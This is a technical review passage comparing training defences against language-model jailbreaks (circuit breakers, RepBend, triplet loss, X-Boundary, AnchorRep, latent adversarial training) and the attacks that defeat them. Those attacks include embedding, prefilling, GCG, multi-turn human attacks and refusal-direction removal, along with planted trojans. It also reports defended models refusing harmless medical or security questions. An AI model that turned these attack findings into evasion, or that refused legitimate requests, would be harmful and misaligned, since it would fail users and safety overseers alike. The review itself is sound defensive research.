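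The prefilling result fits the theory well, since the attack starts the model on a harmful answer, which is when the rerouted states are supposed to take effect. But a loss on outputs can have a similar effect. Qi and colleagues' late refusals also stopped nearly all prefilling attacks. Their model resisted GCG less well than Llama-3 with circuit breakers did, but the base models and attack settings differ, so the gap is only weak evidence about where to put the loss.

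Zou and colleagues did not compare circuit breakers with output-level training on the same harmful and retained texts, which would have been more informative. Their baselines are the untouched models, R2D2 and a probe that reads hidden states, and the probe came close to circuit breakers on several attacks. The attacks were absent from training, as the team claims, but the team chose its training settings using fixed attack cases from HarmBench's validation set, so attacks on the same benchmark influenced the design.

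The method also worked on other kinds of model. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, which takes images as well as text, gave harmful answers to adversarial images 91.0% of the time before rerouting and 14.3% after it. Instructing the model to refuse unsafe questions didn't help, with a rate of 96.2%. Llama-3 was also tested as an agent, on 100 requests for harmful actions such as sending a fraudulent email. When forced to begin its answer with a call to the relevant tool, it complied with 82% of the requests before rerouting and 14% afterwards. Its score on a test of ordinary tool use rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0.

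### Which parts of the recipe matter

On Llama-3, changing the training data made as much difference as one might expect from changing the method. Adding harmful answers without their requests lowered the average success rate over six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving refusals out of the retain set lowered it further, to 0.6%, but made the model less capable, and the team kept the refusals.

The choice of loss also mattered. Training Llama-3 with RMU's loss did not converge. Training converged when each step used a new random target with only positive entries, but not when the random targets were centred on zero. The version that converged had an attack success rate of 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss.

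The random positive targets probably worked because successive targets pointed in similar directions. In thousands of dimensions, two vectors with entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Vectors with entries centred on zero are nearly at right angles to each other, so a series of them averages out to roughly zero.

The ranking was different on Mistral. RMU's loss left 2.8% of attacks successful, compared with 7.0% for the cosine loss, but the model's MT-Bench score was also lower (7.1 against 7.5). Rerouting's main advantages over RMU are therefore that it is easier to train and reduces capability less.

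### Longer hidden states

The unintended growth in the length of rerouted states was clear at layers 10 and 20 with one prefilled opening, but only at layer 20 with another. In both cases, the states changed while the model was still reading the prefilled words. When the team disguised a key word in an opening for Mistral, the states changed only after the model had begun to write. Zou and colleagues say this often happens under attack, with the model starting on the harmful content but lapsing into nonsense before it reveals anything useful.

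Part of the growth may come from the cosine itself. Its gradient with respect to a state $h$, with $g$ for the original state, is

$$\frac{\partial \cos(g,h)}{\partial h} = \frac{1}{\|h\|}\left(\frac{g}{\|g\|} - \cos(g,h)\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}\right),$$

which is at right angles to $h$. Any step at right angles to a vector makes it longer. A vector of length 5 that takes such a step of length 5 ends up with a length of about 7.1. Training changes weights and moves the states only indirectly, so this can't be the full account of an increase that the team calls dramatic.

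The extra length may also help the defence by leaving the upper layers little chance of turning a rerouted state back towards a fluent answer. In Llama-3 and Mistral, each layer rescales its input to a standard size before it computes a correction, so the corrections do not grow with the state's length. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles to a state of length 10 turns the state by 45 degrees, but adding it to a state of length 100 turns the state by only about 6 degrees.

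The team points out that this shift is easy to detect. A service could watch for it, stop the model and show the user a message instead of gibberish.

### Tests by other teams

Zou and colleagues published the work at NeurIPS 2024 and released the two models with circuit breakers. Within weeks, other researchers got much worse results for these models.

In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) repeated the test with a stronger input-embedding attack. The attack's success rate rose from 15.7% to 100% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 100% on Llama-3. They consider such attacks unrealistic against closed models because they require the weights, and Zou and colleagues had also called them an unrealistically strong threat. The stronger attack also succeeded against other models, so circuit breakers are no worse than the alternatives in this respect.

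The result still damages the theory, because Zou and colleagues claimed to remove a model's ability to produce harmful output, and a 100% success rate means the model kept that ability for every request in the test. They had included embedding attacks to represent the worst an attacker could do. The result also shows that the original 9.6% measured how well one search worked, not how many harmful answers an attacker could still reach. The low GCG figure could have the same weakness, but the embedding result doesn't show how large the error would be.

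Thompson and Sklar tried two attacks of their own on the Llama-3 model and rated it moderately vulnerable to one and highly vulnerable to the other. In the discussion thread under *breaking circuit breakers*, a commenter objected that the "moderate" rating came from tuning an attack on a single example and testing it on the same one, which doesn't show how much harder the defence makes an attack. One of the post's authors replied that a working attack had been very easy to find and took four tries. Another reader argued that a defence against adversaries has to hold in the worst case, so single failures count. Both readers are right, because one successful attack refutes a claim of complete robustness but is far too little data to estimate a success rate.

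The most informative test is in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). The team hired experienced human testers to attack four defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct through a chat window, without access to the weights. Up to three testers tried each of 240 HarmBench requests, and each tester had at most 30 minutes per request. The team also ran six automated attacks and counted a request as broken if any of the six succeeded.

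| Defence | Human testers (%) | Any of six automated attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7 | 8.3 |
| DERTA | 87.9 | 68.3 |

The figures for automated attacks agree with the original paper. Li and colleagues measured 2.9% for GCG and 5.4% for PAIR, compared with 2.5% and 7.5% in Zou and colleagues' paper. The published results were therefore reproducible, but they poorly predicted how well a patient human attacker could do. A successful human attack on circuit breakers took 13.9 minutes on average.

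DERTA is an output-level method that trains refusals at later points in an answer, much as Qi and colleagues do. Circuit breakers did much better than DERTA against both kinds of attacker, and human attackers succeeded less often against them than against any of the other three defences. This is some of the best evidence for a loss on hidden states, because the base model and the requests were the same. However, the training data differed, and the testers' skill may have varied between defences. The team also gives no human result for the undefended Llama-3, so it is unclear how much protection survived.

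More than nine in ten of the successful human attacks across the four defences took several turns of conversation. Zou and colleagues limited their claim to single-turn conversations, so this result doesn't contradict it. The result still bears on their argument, because if harmful answers come from the same internal states whatever the prompt, the length of the conversation should make little difference.

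Human testers also got past RMU. Li and colleagues applied it to Llama-3 and asked testers to recover the hazardous biology knowledge it was meant to remove, with 43 questions and no time limit. The testers' success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined. They succeeded less often than against any of the four defences on HarmBench, but Li and colleagues advise against comparing the two settings because the questions and grading differed.

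Circuit breaking had a more favourable result in experiments that plotted attack success against the number of attempts. Hughes, commenting online on these experiments, reported that it changed the slope of the curve "a bit" compared with plain Llama-3, and took this as some evidence that it does more than shift the curve. Most defences probably lower the whole curve, which an attacker can offset by multiplying the attempts by a fixed factor. With a flatter curve, each further gain takes more attempts than the last.

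Later papers cite whichever of these results supports their argument. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* credits circuit breakers with near-zero success rates against unseen single-turn attacks. *Revisiting JBShield*, also from 2026, cites Schwinn and Geisler's 100% attack success rate as part of the standard that new defences of this kind must meet under adaptive attack. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) describe a decade-long pattern in which most improvised defences looked effective until someone evaluated them properly. Circuit breakers fit that pattern only partly, because nobody has overturned their results against standard automated attacks.

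### Refusals of harmless requests

Zou and colleagues measured how often models refused 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Circuit breakers raised the refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6% of these requests.

Thompson and Sklar used OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts meant to provoke refusals in models that react to alarming words. Circuit-breaker training raised Llama-3's refusal rate on these prompts from 4% to 38.5%. The resulting model refused more often than Claude 3 Opus on OR-Bench, but less often on WildChat.

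The two measurements are compatible because few ordinary requests resemble those in OR-Bench. If one in twenty did, an increase in the refusal rate from 4% to 38.5% on those requests would raise the overall rate by less than two percentage points. The extra refusals affect people who ask about medicine, crime or security for legitimate reasons.

In the discussion thread, one of the post's authors reported that the model refused to help someone who had Covid, could barely breathe and wanted to get treatment "without breaking the law". The author suspected that training had made the model react to particular words. Another participant disagreed, noting that the model also refused harmful requests in French and ones without telltale words. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* describes a similar sensitivity in RMU, which distorts every token that follows a hazardous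 keyword in a prompt.

Li and colleagues' testers similarly reported that a single gibberish reply spoiled the rest of the conversation, so they had to start again. One complained that even a general question about what doctors do could end in gibberish once the answer mentioned disease. Li and colleagues list this comment under circuit breakers, but the tester refers to a "virology" defence and may have been thinking of the RMU model.

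Thompson and Sklar object that part of the improvement in the attack results may come simply from the model refusing more requests. Zou and colleagues did match refusal rates when they compared circuit breakers with probes, but they did so on WildChat, where borderline requests are rare. Matching the rates on OR-Bench would be a stricter test. The critics still viewed the work favorably overall, and one of them called it "a major step forward in adversarial defense".

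### Cygnet

Gray Swan AI, where several members of the team work, built Cygnet from Llama-3-8B-Instruct by combining circuit breakers with other methods of controlling hidden states. In the original paper, Cygnet had an attack success rate of 0.0% in nine of the ten settings and 7.9% in the other, an attack on input embeddings. Its MT-Bench score rose to 8.21. Zou and colleagues describe the reduction in harmful output as about two orders of magnitude, but the average attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 0.8%, a factor of about 48.

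People jailbroke Cygnet despite those zeros. A participant in the discussion thread said someone did it in three hours. Li and colleagues' testers, using Gray Swan's API in the summer of 2024, succeeded on 70.4% of requests, compared with 51.7% for circuit breakers alone, even though Cygnet had looked stronger in every automated test. Different testers or a different system prompt might explain some of the gap. One tester also found that Cygnet would not discuss some simple, harmless topics.

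In Gray Swan's chat service, the conversation ended as soon as a circuit breaker triggered, so Cygnet's altered states also served as a detector. The API let users continue the conversation, and counting what testers obtained after a circuit breaker triggered raises their success rate to 77.5%.

Cygnet is the only deployed model publicly known to use circuit breakers. Gray Swan has not released Cygnet's weights or details of the rest of its training, so outsiders can't tell how much of the model's behaviour comes from rerouting.

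## Representation bending and the triplet loss

Circuit breakers turn harmful hidden states away from their original direction, but the loss doesn't specify where those states should end up or keep them away from the states of harmless text. Two methods from 2025 try to fix both problems. Representation Bending (RepBend) makes the states of unsafe requests resemble one another. The triplet loss of Simko and colleagues does the same and also pushes harmful and harmless states apart. Both methods train adapters inside the model's layers, so their losses can change the states they are computed from.

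### The four terms of RepBend

RepBend grew out of activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's hidden states while it runs. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, turned the same simple vector arithmetic into a training loss. Let $v$ be the difference between a text's hidden states in the model under training and in the original model. The loss is

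$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RB}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|v_s\|_2 \;-\; \alpha\,\|v_u\|_2 \;-\; \beta\,C(A_u) \;+\; \gamma\,D_{\text{KL}} .$$

The first term, a retain loss, penalises any shift $v_s$ on safe text, which includes ordinary conversations and refusals of harmful requests. The second term rewards a large shift $v_u$ on harmful answers.

In the third term, $C(A_u)$ is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of states in a set of unsafe requests, some paired with harmful answers and others with refusals. Since the first term holds the refusal states in place, increasing this similarity should pull the harmful-answer states towards them.

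The last term is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities on harmless text, so RepBend trains on output probabilities as well as hidden states.

The team set $\alpha$ to 0.5, $\beta$ to 0.1 and $\gamma$ to 0.3. If the safe states have shifted by 2 and the harmful ones by 10, with an average cosine of 0.6 and a divergence of 0.05, the loss is 1 − 5 − 0.06 + 0.015, or about −4.0. The retain term covers every layer, but the second term covers only layer 20 and above, where the team's search found the greatest benefit.

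### A distance without a limit

The second term has no lower bound, because every extra unit of distance on harmful text lowers the loss by 0.5, however far the states have already moved. The similarity term can change the loss by at most 0.2, so it soon becomes negligible compared with the distance.

The model can get worse on harmless text as a result. Each unit of shift on safe text adds 0.5 to the loss, and each unit on harmful text subtracts 0.5. If a weight update moves harmful states 3 units further and safe states 2 units further, the sum of these two terms falls by 0.5. Only the KL term can then prevent the update, and only if the update changes the output probabilities on harmless text enough. Circuit breakers, by contrast, stop pushing a harmful state once it is at right angles to the original state.

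The result therefore depends on when training stops. Yousefpour and colleagues tried run lengths from 150 to 600 steps and chose 300 for Mistral-7B and 450 for Llama-3-8B. They list sensitivity to the settings, especially the loss weights, as a limitation.

### RepBend against circuit breakers, RMU and NPO

Yousefpour and colleagues compared RepBend with two hidden-state methods, circuit breakers and RMU, and with Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), an output-level unlearning method. NPO needs no paired answers, and the team used safe text as its retain set.

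The table averages attack success over five sets of harmful prompts, most of them ready-made jailbreaks, and over three attacks that exploit access to the model: GCG, prefilling and input embeddings. The next column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking WildJailbreak prompts that the model answered. Capability is an average over eight benchmarks, and all other figures are percentages.

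| Model and training | Prompt sets | Attacks with model access | Harmless prompts answered | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, original | 14.1 | 67.2 | 92.0 | 67.1 |
| Llama-3, NPO | 1.1 | 26.5 | 43.2 | 66.7 |
| Llama-3, RMU | 7.9 | 15.6 | 72.4 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3, circuit breakers (retrained) | 2.9 | 18.0 | 89.2 | 66.6 |
| Llama-3, RepBend | 3.0 | 3.3 | 89.2 | 65.9 |
| Mistral, original | 46.5 | 84.2 | 100.0 | 59.2 |
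| Mistral, NPO | 1.2 | 13.6 | 70.0 | 53.9 |
| Mistral, RMU | 11.9 | 23.3 | 90.4 | 47.3 |
| Mistral, circuit breakers (retrained) | 13.9 | 28.1 | 97.6 | 59.0 |
| Mistral, RepBend | 3.5 | 2.8 | 93.6 | 57.7 |

NPO did best on the fixed prompts but also refused many harmless ones. Yousefpour and colleagues attribute its weaker results against the other attacks to its loss, which targets only the outputs. This explanation is doubtful because, in their own table, NPO on Mistral resisted those attacks better than RMU and the retrained circuit breakers, which both train on hidden states. RepBend's lead therefore seems to come from its specific method rather than from training on hidden states in general.

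The team also trained Llama-3 with DPO and with supervised fine-tuning on safe answers. Fine-tuning came close to RepBend on plain harmful requests (1.6% versus 0.3%) and on WildGuardTest, a mixture of plain and disguised requests (10.2% versus 7.3%). But fine-tuning lowered the model's conversation quality score from 7.84 to 6.88, whereas RepBend's was 7.71. DPO cut the WildGuardTest figure to 0.7% but answered only 28.4% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. The paper gives no results for either method against GCG, prefilling or embedding attacks, where a difference between training on hidden states and training on output probabilities would matter most.

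The models differed more sharply when the team edited their weights to suppress refusal. On plain harmful requests, this attack succeeded 80.3% of the time against the original Llama-3 and 76.9% against NPO, but only 33.8% against the public circuit-breaker model and 5.9% against RepBend. This fits the idea that an output loss can leave harmful processing intact behind a refusal. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) used a stronger attack that repeatedly re-estimates and removes the refusal direction. On Llama-3, it succeeded 58% of the time even against the best trained defence they compared.

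RepBend was also weaker against another embedding attack, SCAV, which succeeded on 39.1% of requests to Llama-3. Fine-tuning on unsafe data brought the harmful behaviour back.

### Four properties and a relative distance

Simko and colleagues began with four properties they wanted the new hidden states to have, and checked which of them each loss directly encourages.

| Desired property | Circuit breakers | RepBend | Triplet loss |
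|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless states stay near their originals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful states move away from their originals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful states resemble one another | No | Yes | Yes |
| New harmless and harmful states lie apart | No | No | Yes |

The third property should prevent detailed answers to particular harmful requests and encourage uniform replies, such as refusals. The fourth should help the model distinguish the two kinds of text.

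A triplet loss, which researchers first developed for face recognition, compares two distances. It asks that an example lie closer to a "positive" example than to a "negative" one by at least a margin. Simko and colleagues use one such loss for harmful text and another for harmless text. Let $h$ be a state in the original model, $h'$ the corresponding state in the new one, and $\mu'$ the mean of the new harmful states in the batch. With $d$ for distance, the two losses are

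$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} = \max\big(0,\; d(h'_{\text{harm}},\mu') - d(h'_{\text{harm}},h_{\text{harm}}) + m_h\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} = \max\big(0,\; d(h'_{\text{safe}},h_{\text{safe}}) - d(h'_{\text{safe}},\mu') + m_s\big).$$

The triplet loss trains the model to place each harmful hidden state closer to the other harmful states than to its own position before training, and to keep each harmless state closer to its position before training than to the harmful states. The full loss also includes a KL term on the output probabilities for harmless text.

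This example uses two dimensions, Euclidean distance and margins of 3. A harmful state starts at (3, 0), a harmless one starts at (0, 0), and the harmful mean is at (6, 8). Early in training, both states have moved to (3, 4), so they are identical at this layer. The table keeps the mean fixed for simplicity, though in practice it moves with the harmful states.

| State | Distance from original | Distance from harmful mean | Loss |
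|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, at (3, 4) | 4 | 5 | 5 − 4 + 3 = 4 |
| Harmful, after moving to (3, 8) | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Harmless, at (3, 4) | 5 | 5 | 5 − 5 + 3 = 3 |
| Harmless, after returning to (0, 0) | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Both losses stop pushing once they reach the margin, which removes RepBend's incentive to move states without limit.

However, a loss of zero doesn't guarantee a tight cluster. If every harmful state shifts by the same long vector, the distances between them stay the same while their distances from the old positions grow. With the harmful margin of 1,500 that the team used, states at a distance of 10 from their mean reach a loss of zero after a common shift of 1,510.

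The team's distance measure adds Euclidean and cosine distance with equal weight. Cosine distance never exceeds 2, so meeting the margins of 1,500 for harmful text and 500 for harmless text depends almost entirely on the Euclidean distance.

### The earlier losses as special cases

Simko and colleagues show that their formula contains the two earlier losses. To recover circuit breakers, set the distance to the harmful mean to zero in both terms, use cosine distance from the old harmful state and choose a harmful margin of 1. The harmful loss becomes

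$$\max\big(0,\; -(1-\cos(h'_{\text{harm}},h_{\text{harm}})) + 1\big) = \max\big(0,\; \cos(h'_{\text{harm}},h_{\text{harm}})\big),$$

which is the rerouting loss. The harmless term, with a margin of zero, reduces to a distance from the original state.

The triplet loss corresponds to RepBend when it uses Euclidean distance from the old harmful state, cosine distance to the harmful mean, and a margin so large that the loss is never clipped at zero. The margin then only adds a constant to the loss, which doesn't change the gradient, so training keeps pushing the harmful states outwards indefinitely. The correspondence is looser here because RepBend compares states in pairs, while the triplet loss compares each state with a mean. For vectors scaled to length 1, the pairwise similarity and the similarity to the mean both rise with the length of the mean vector, so they have the same optimum, but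 their gradients differ in size.

### Adversarial hard negatives

Llama-3 already refuses most plain harmful requests, so the hidden states it produces on them may provide little information about the states behind a successful jailbreak. Simko and colleagues address this with "hard negatives", an idea from contrastive learning, which trains models by comparing examples. A hard negative is an example that a model easily confuses with the opposite class, in this case a harmful state that looks harmless.

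To generate such states, the team inserts a small linear module between two layers, trains it to make the model produce harmful answers, and uses the resulting states as harmful examples in the triplet loss. Every 30 steps, the team starts a new module at a random layer between 0 and 20, and updates it at every other training step so that it keeps up with the defence. About 30% of the harmful states come from the attacked model and the rest from ordinary text. This form of adversarial training inside the network can take 12 hours on one H200 graphics processor, far longer than circuit breakers take.

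### A shared test on Llama-3-8B

Simko and colleagues attacked the public circuit-breaker and RepBend models alongside their own. They used GCG, its newer variant REINFORCE-GCG, and an embedding attack. For the embedding attack, they tried six configurations on each of 41 requests and kept the most harmful result. The HarmBench classifier (HB) and a classifier version of StrongREJECT (SR) scored the answers. SR scores range from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as a successful attack. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

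| Defence | REINFORCE-GCG: HB | SR | GCG: HB | SR | Embeddings: HB | SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 52.5 | 40.0 | 31.3 | 18.8 | 100.0 | 90.2 |
| Circuit breakers | 13.8 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 90.2 | 29.3 |
| RepBend | 11.3 | 6.3 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 73.2 | 39.0 |
| Triplet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.9 | 12.2 |
| Triplet with hard negatives | 3.8 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 75.6 | 4.9 |

The samples are small. The paper reports 80 requests for each GCG attack, although the defended models' percentages fit 70 better (1.4% is one in 70). On embedding attacks, the HarmBench counts are 27 requests for the triplet model and 30 for RepBend, a difference that could easily be chance. The StrongREJECT difference, 5 against 16, is much harder to explain by chance.

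The re-test found a 73.2% attack success rate against RepBend, while Yousefpour and colleagues reported 3.3% for their own embedding attack on Llama-3. Both teams used the HarmBench classifier, and much of the gap probably comes from how hard each searched for a successful attack. In the re-test, each of the six attack configurations alone succeeded between 2% and 37% of the time. If their successes were independent, at least one would succeed on about 83% of requests, somewhat more than the 73.2% observed.

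Testing only one attack configuration could also have reversed the ranking of RepBend and circuit breakers. By StrongREJECT, one configuration succeeded 20% of the time against RepBend and 2% against circuit breakers, while another succeeded 2% of the time against RepBend and 12% against circuit breakers. Across all six configurations, the success rate was at most 10% against the triplet model and at most 5% against the version with hard negatives.

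### Why the two judges disagree

An embedding attack forces the model to start with a compliant opening. The defences often disrupt the answer partway through, leaving a cooperative first sentence followed by nonsense. Simko and colleagues observe that the HarmBench classifier tends to classify such an answer as harmful based on its opening. StrongREJECT gives it a low score because it is of little use to a reader.

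The two measures also rank the defences differently. Circuit breakers do worse than RepBend when scored by HarmBench (37 requests against 30) but better when scored by StrongREJECT (12 against 16). When an attack gets RepBend to begin a harmful answer, the rest of the answer apparently stays coherent more often than with circuit breakers. Similarly, the triplet model produces more harmful openings but fewer useful answers with hard negatives.

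StrongREJECT better measures whether an attacker obtains usable instructions. The HarmBench figure still matters because a model that starts to comply with two thirds of requests is safe only if the later disruption works every time. A garbled answer can also contain a useful detail despite a low overall score.

### Damage to ordinary answers

The same re-test found serious damage in the public RepBend model. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, fell from 75.4% to 49.1%, while the triplet model scored 74.3% and the circuit-breaker model scored 75.4%. RepBend's score on the part of TruthfulQA where the model writes its own answers fell from 46.4% to 2.1%. In one example, the model began to add up the insects in a garden and then repeated a meaningless syllable.

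Yousefpour and colleagues had measured only a small drop on GSM8K, from 74.5% to 73.0%. All their GSM8K scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 questions. Sampling error with 200 questions is about three points, too small to explain a gap of 24 points. The two tests may have used different prompt formats or versions of the model. In the re-test, RepBend didn't lower Mistral's GSM8K score, so the collapse isn't a general property of the method.

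The RepBend paper had already reported this garbling, but in only 3 of 320 answers to harmful requests on Llama-3. It suggests that models with weaker initial safety training need more bending and produce more garbled text. Gibberish is tolerable in response to a harmful request, but on arithmetic it suggests that training moved harmless states too, which an unlimited distance term makes more likely.

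### The contribution of each loss term

To find out which property helps, Simko and colleagues trained versions of their model with parts of the loss removed. The rest of the training recipe stayed the same, unlike in the comparison with public models. Each figure is the number of embedding attacks, out of 41, that succeeded.

| Version | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| Move harmful states away only (like circuit breakers) | 38 | 9 |
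| Also pull harmful states together (like RepBend) | 32 | 3 |
| Also separate harmless from harmful | 27 | 5 |
| Also use hard negatives | 31 | 2 |

Pulling harmful states together improved results on both measures. Adding explicit separation, which distinguishes the triplet loss from its predecessors, lowered one count by five and raised the other by two. It reduced the number of successful GCG attacks by one. Simko and colleagues conclude that the separation term is important, but these attack results don't establish that.

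The RepBend-like version has the same kinds of terms as RepBend but adds margins and mixes distance measures. By StrongREJECT's scoring, 3 attacks succeeded against it, compared with 16 against the public RepBend model. It scored 73.8% on GSM8K. How a loss limits the distance it pushes representations may therefore matter more than whether it separates the two groups, though differences in training between the two models could explain some of the gap.

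The team offers another argument for separation, based on a new measure, the Mean Minimum Distance Ratio (MMDR). It tests whether a defence shifts hidden states as much when a harmful text appears in another form. The researchers translated 159 harmful requests and answers into five languages and also randomised their capital letters. For each text $i$ with variants $a$, they took the smallest ratio of shifts and averaged over the $N$ texts:

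$$\mathrm{MMDR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{a}\frac{d(h'_a,h_a)}{d(h'_i,h_i)} .$$

If training moves the plain text by 10, its French version by 9 and its oddly capitalised version by 7, the ratio for that text is 0.7. With Euclidean distance, circuit breakers scored 0.63, RepBend 0.70 and the full triplet loss 0.80. Without its separation term, the triplet loss scored 0.78, so the term adds little here too.

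A high ratio also doesn't prove that a model is safe, because it measures how consistently the hidden states move, not whether the model refuses the translated request. A defence that shifted every text by the same amount, including harmless ones, would score a perfect 1.

### Weaker results on Mistral

The triplet loss was much less effective on Mistral-7B with the same settings. Measured by HarmBench, embedding attacks succeeded on 40 of 41 requests, compared with 35 for circuit breakers. Measured by StrongREJECT, they succeeded on 14, compared with 17 for circuit breakers. Capability scores barely changed. Simko and colleagues didn't retune the loss for Mistral, and they suggest that each architecture may need its own tuning.

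### X-Boundary and the cost of imprecise boundaries

Explicitly separating harmful from harmless states may help ordinary users more than it improves security. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that existing defences refuse harmless questions because the states of borderline questions, such as one about the effects of methamphetamine on the body, lie among the harmful ones. A loss that disrupts harmful states then disrupts the borderline ones as well.

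X-Boundary keeps the circuit breakers' rerouting and retain losses and adds a separation loss. For a refusal $r$ and a harmless borderline answer $b$, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} = \max\big(0,\; \cos(h'_r, h_b)\big).$$

The loss is zero once the refusal's new state is at an angle of 90 degrees or more to the borderline answer's original state. It uses refusals because Lu and colleagues expect rerouted harmful states to end up near them. The retain loss keeps refusals near their original states, so the two losses conflict whenever the original states of refusals and borderline answers are similar.

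The team also ran one of the few direct comparisons between the two families. They adapted supervised fine-tuning, DPO and circuit breakers to multi-turn attacks, using harmful conversations from the same dataset for all three. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks for one such method, ActorAttack, and the percentage of harmless OR-Bench prompts refused.

| Training | Llama-3-8B: attack | Refusals | Qwen2.5-7B: attack | Refusals | Mistral-7B: attack | Refusals |
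|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 58.5 | 8.0 | 76.0 | 1.7 | 70.0 | 4.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19.5 | 22.0 | 21.0 | 29.3 | 37.5 | 29.3 |
| DPO | 17.5 | 17.3 | 38.0 | 11.7 | 44.5 | 20.3 |
| Circuit breakers | 16.5 | 36.0 | 15.5 | 34.0 | 15.0 | 55.0 |
| X-Boundary | 16.5 | 8.0 | 17.5 | 5.3 | 16.0 | 10.3 |

On Llama-3, training on outputs protected about as well as training on hidden states. On Mistral, DPO and fine-tuning let through more than twice as many attacks as circuit breakers. X-Boundary protected no better than circuit breakers, and slightly worse on two models, but it refused far fewer harmless prompts. On Mistral and Qwen, it let through fewer attacks and refused fewer harmless prompts than either output-level method.

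This is better evidence for hidden-state training than the GRACE comparison, though the methods still didn't use identical training examples. X-Boundary's retain set contains borderline answers, and adding the same answers to the data for DPO or fine-tuning might reduce refusals there too. The attacks were also standard ones, not adapted to the defence. On PHTest, another set of harmless prompts, X-Boundary still raised Llama-3's refusal rate from 13.7% to 28.7%.

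### Garbled answers in a later comparison

In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) tested circuit breakers, RepBend, RMU and the triplet loss against 2,000 GCG prompts, most of which came from attacks on other models. They also used OR-Bench to check for gibberish in response to harmless requests, which a count of refusals can miss. Their circuit-breaker version of Llama-3 garbled 77% of its answers, and the Mistral version garbled 22.1%. Mistral trained with the triplet loss garbled 33.6%, its refusal rate rose by 17.6 points, and its MT-Bench score fell by 2.36 points on a 10-point scale.

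That last result conflicts with Simko and colleagues' finding that the triplet loss left Mistral's general abilities intact. The conflict may be partly due to the tests, since most of Simko and colleagues' benchmarks were multiple-choice and none focused on harmless questions with alarming words, where a hidden-state defence is most likely to misfire. Wertheizer and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, and poor settings for the older methods could have made the damage worse.

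AnchorRep makes a model's hidden states on harmful prompts less similar in structure to those of a different, frozen model. When strong enough, this change alone also garbled harmless answers, so AnchorRep also includes terms that preserve hidden states and output probabilities on harmless text. The combined method cut the success rate of attacks transferred from other models to 1.1% or less on all five models tested and produced no garbled answers on OR-Bench. Embedding attacks aimed directly at the two largest defended models, which have 14 billion parameters each, still succeeded between 40% and 88% of the time.

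## Latent adversarial training: disturbing hidden states, scoring the output

Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs the model's hidden states but computes its loss only on the output text. An inner step searches for a limited disturbance that would produce a harmful answer, and an outer step trains the model to answer safely despite it. Simko and colleagues also use a small attacker inside the network, which generates their hard negatives, but their loss measures distances between hidden states, whereas LAT's has no target for where the hidden states of harmful or harmless text should lie.

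### The min-max objective

Split the model at one layer. The lower part, $f_\theta$, turns a request $x$ into hidden states, and the upper part, $g_\theta$, turns those states into token probabilities. With $y$ for the safe answer, LAT solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is usually the cross-entropy on the answer's tokens, as in supervised fine-tuning. The inner maximisation holds the weights fixed and searches for the vector $\delta$, of length at most $\epsilon$, that makes the safe answer least likely. If $\epsilon$ is 6 and a search step produces (6, 8), which has length 10, the algorithm shrinks the vector to (3.6, 4.8) and continues from there. The outer minimisation then updates the weights with the disturbance in place. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak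 Mitigators* (2026) uses 16 search steps and four weight updates in each round.

This version is untargeted, so the attacker succeeds with anything that isn't the safe answer, including gibberish. A targeted attacker instead minimises the loss on a particular harmful answer $\tilde y$:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, \tilde y_i\big).$$

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) argue in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* for attacking hidden states, even though users can't touch them. A developer can't search every possible prompt, but many prompts that cause the same failure may pass through similar hidden states, which are easier to reach directly. Some of the disturbed states will correspond to no real prompt, so part of the training may be wasted. The training also doesn't cover jailbreaks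 that move the hidden states further than $\epsilon$.

### From planted triggers to jailbreaks

Casper and colleagues used untargeted LAT against unfamiliar attacks and trojans, which are triggers planted through the training data. In image classification, LAT improved the trade-off between normal accuracy and resistance to unfamiliar attacks by 68% more than adversarial training on the input did. In text classification, the advantage was only about 1%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, LAT removed trojans better than training against attacks on the input embeddings with one dataset but worse with another, and some settings entrenched the trojans. They did not test jailbreaks.

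Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, did, using a targeted attacker. Let $P_\delta(c)$ and $P_\delta(r)$ be the probabilities of the safe and harmful answers under the disturbance. The attacker and the model minimise mirror-image losses:

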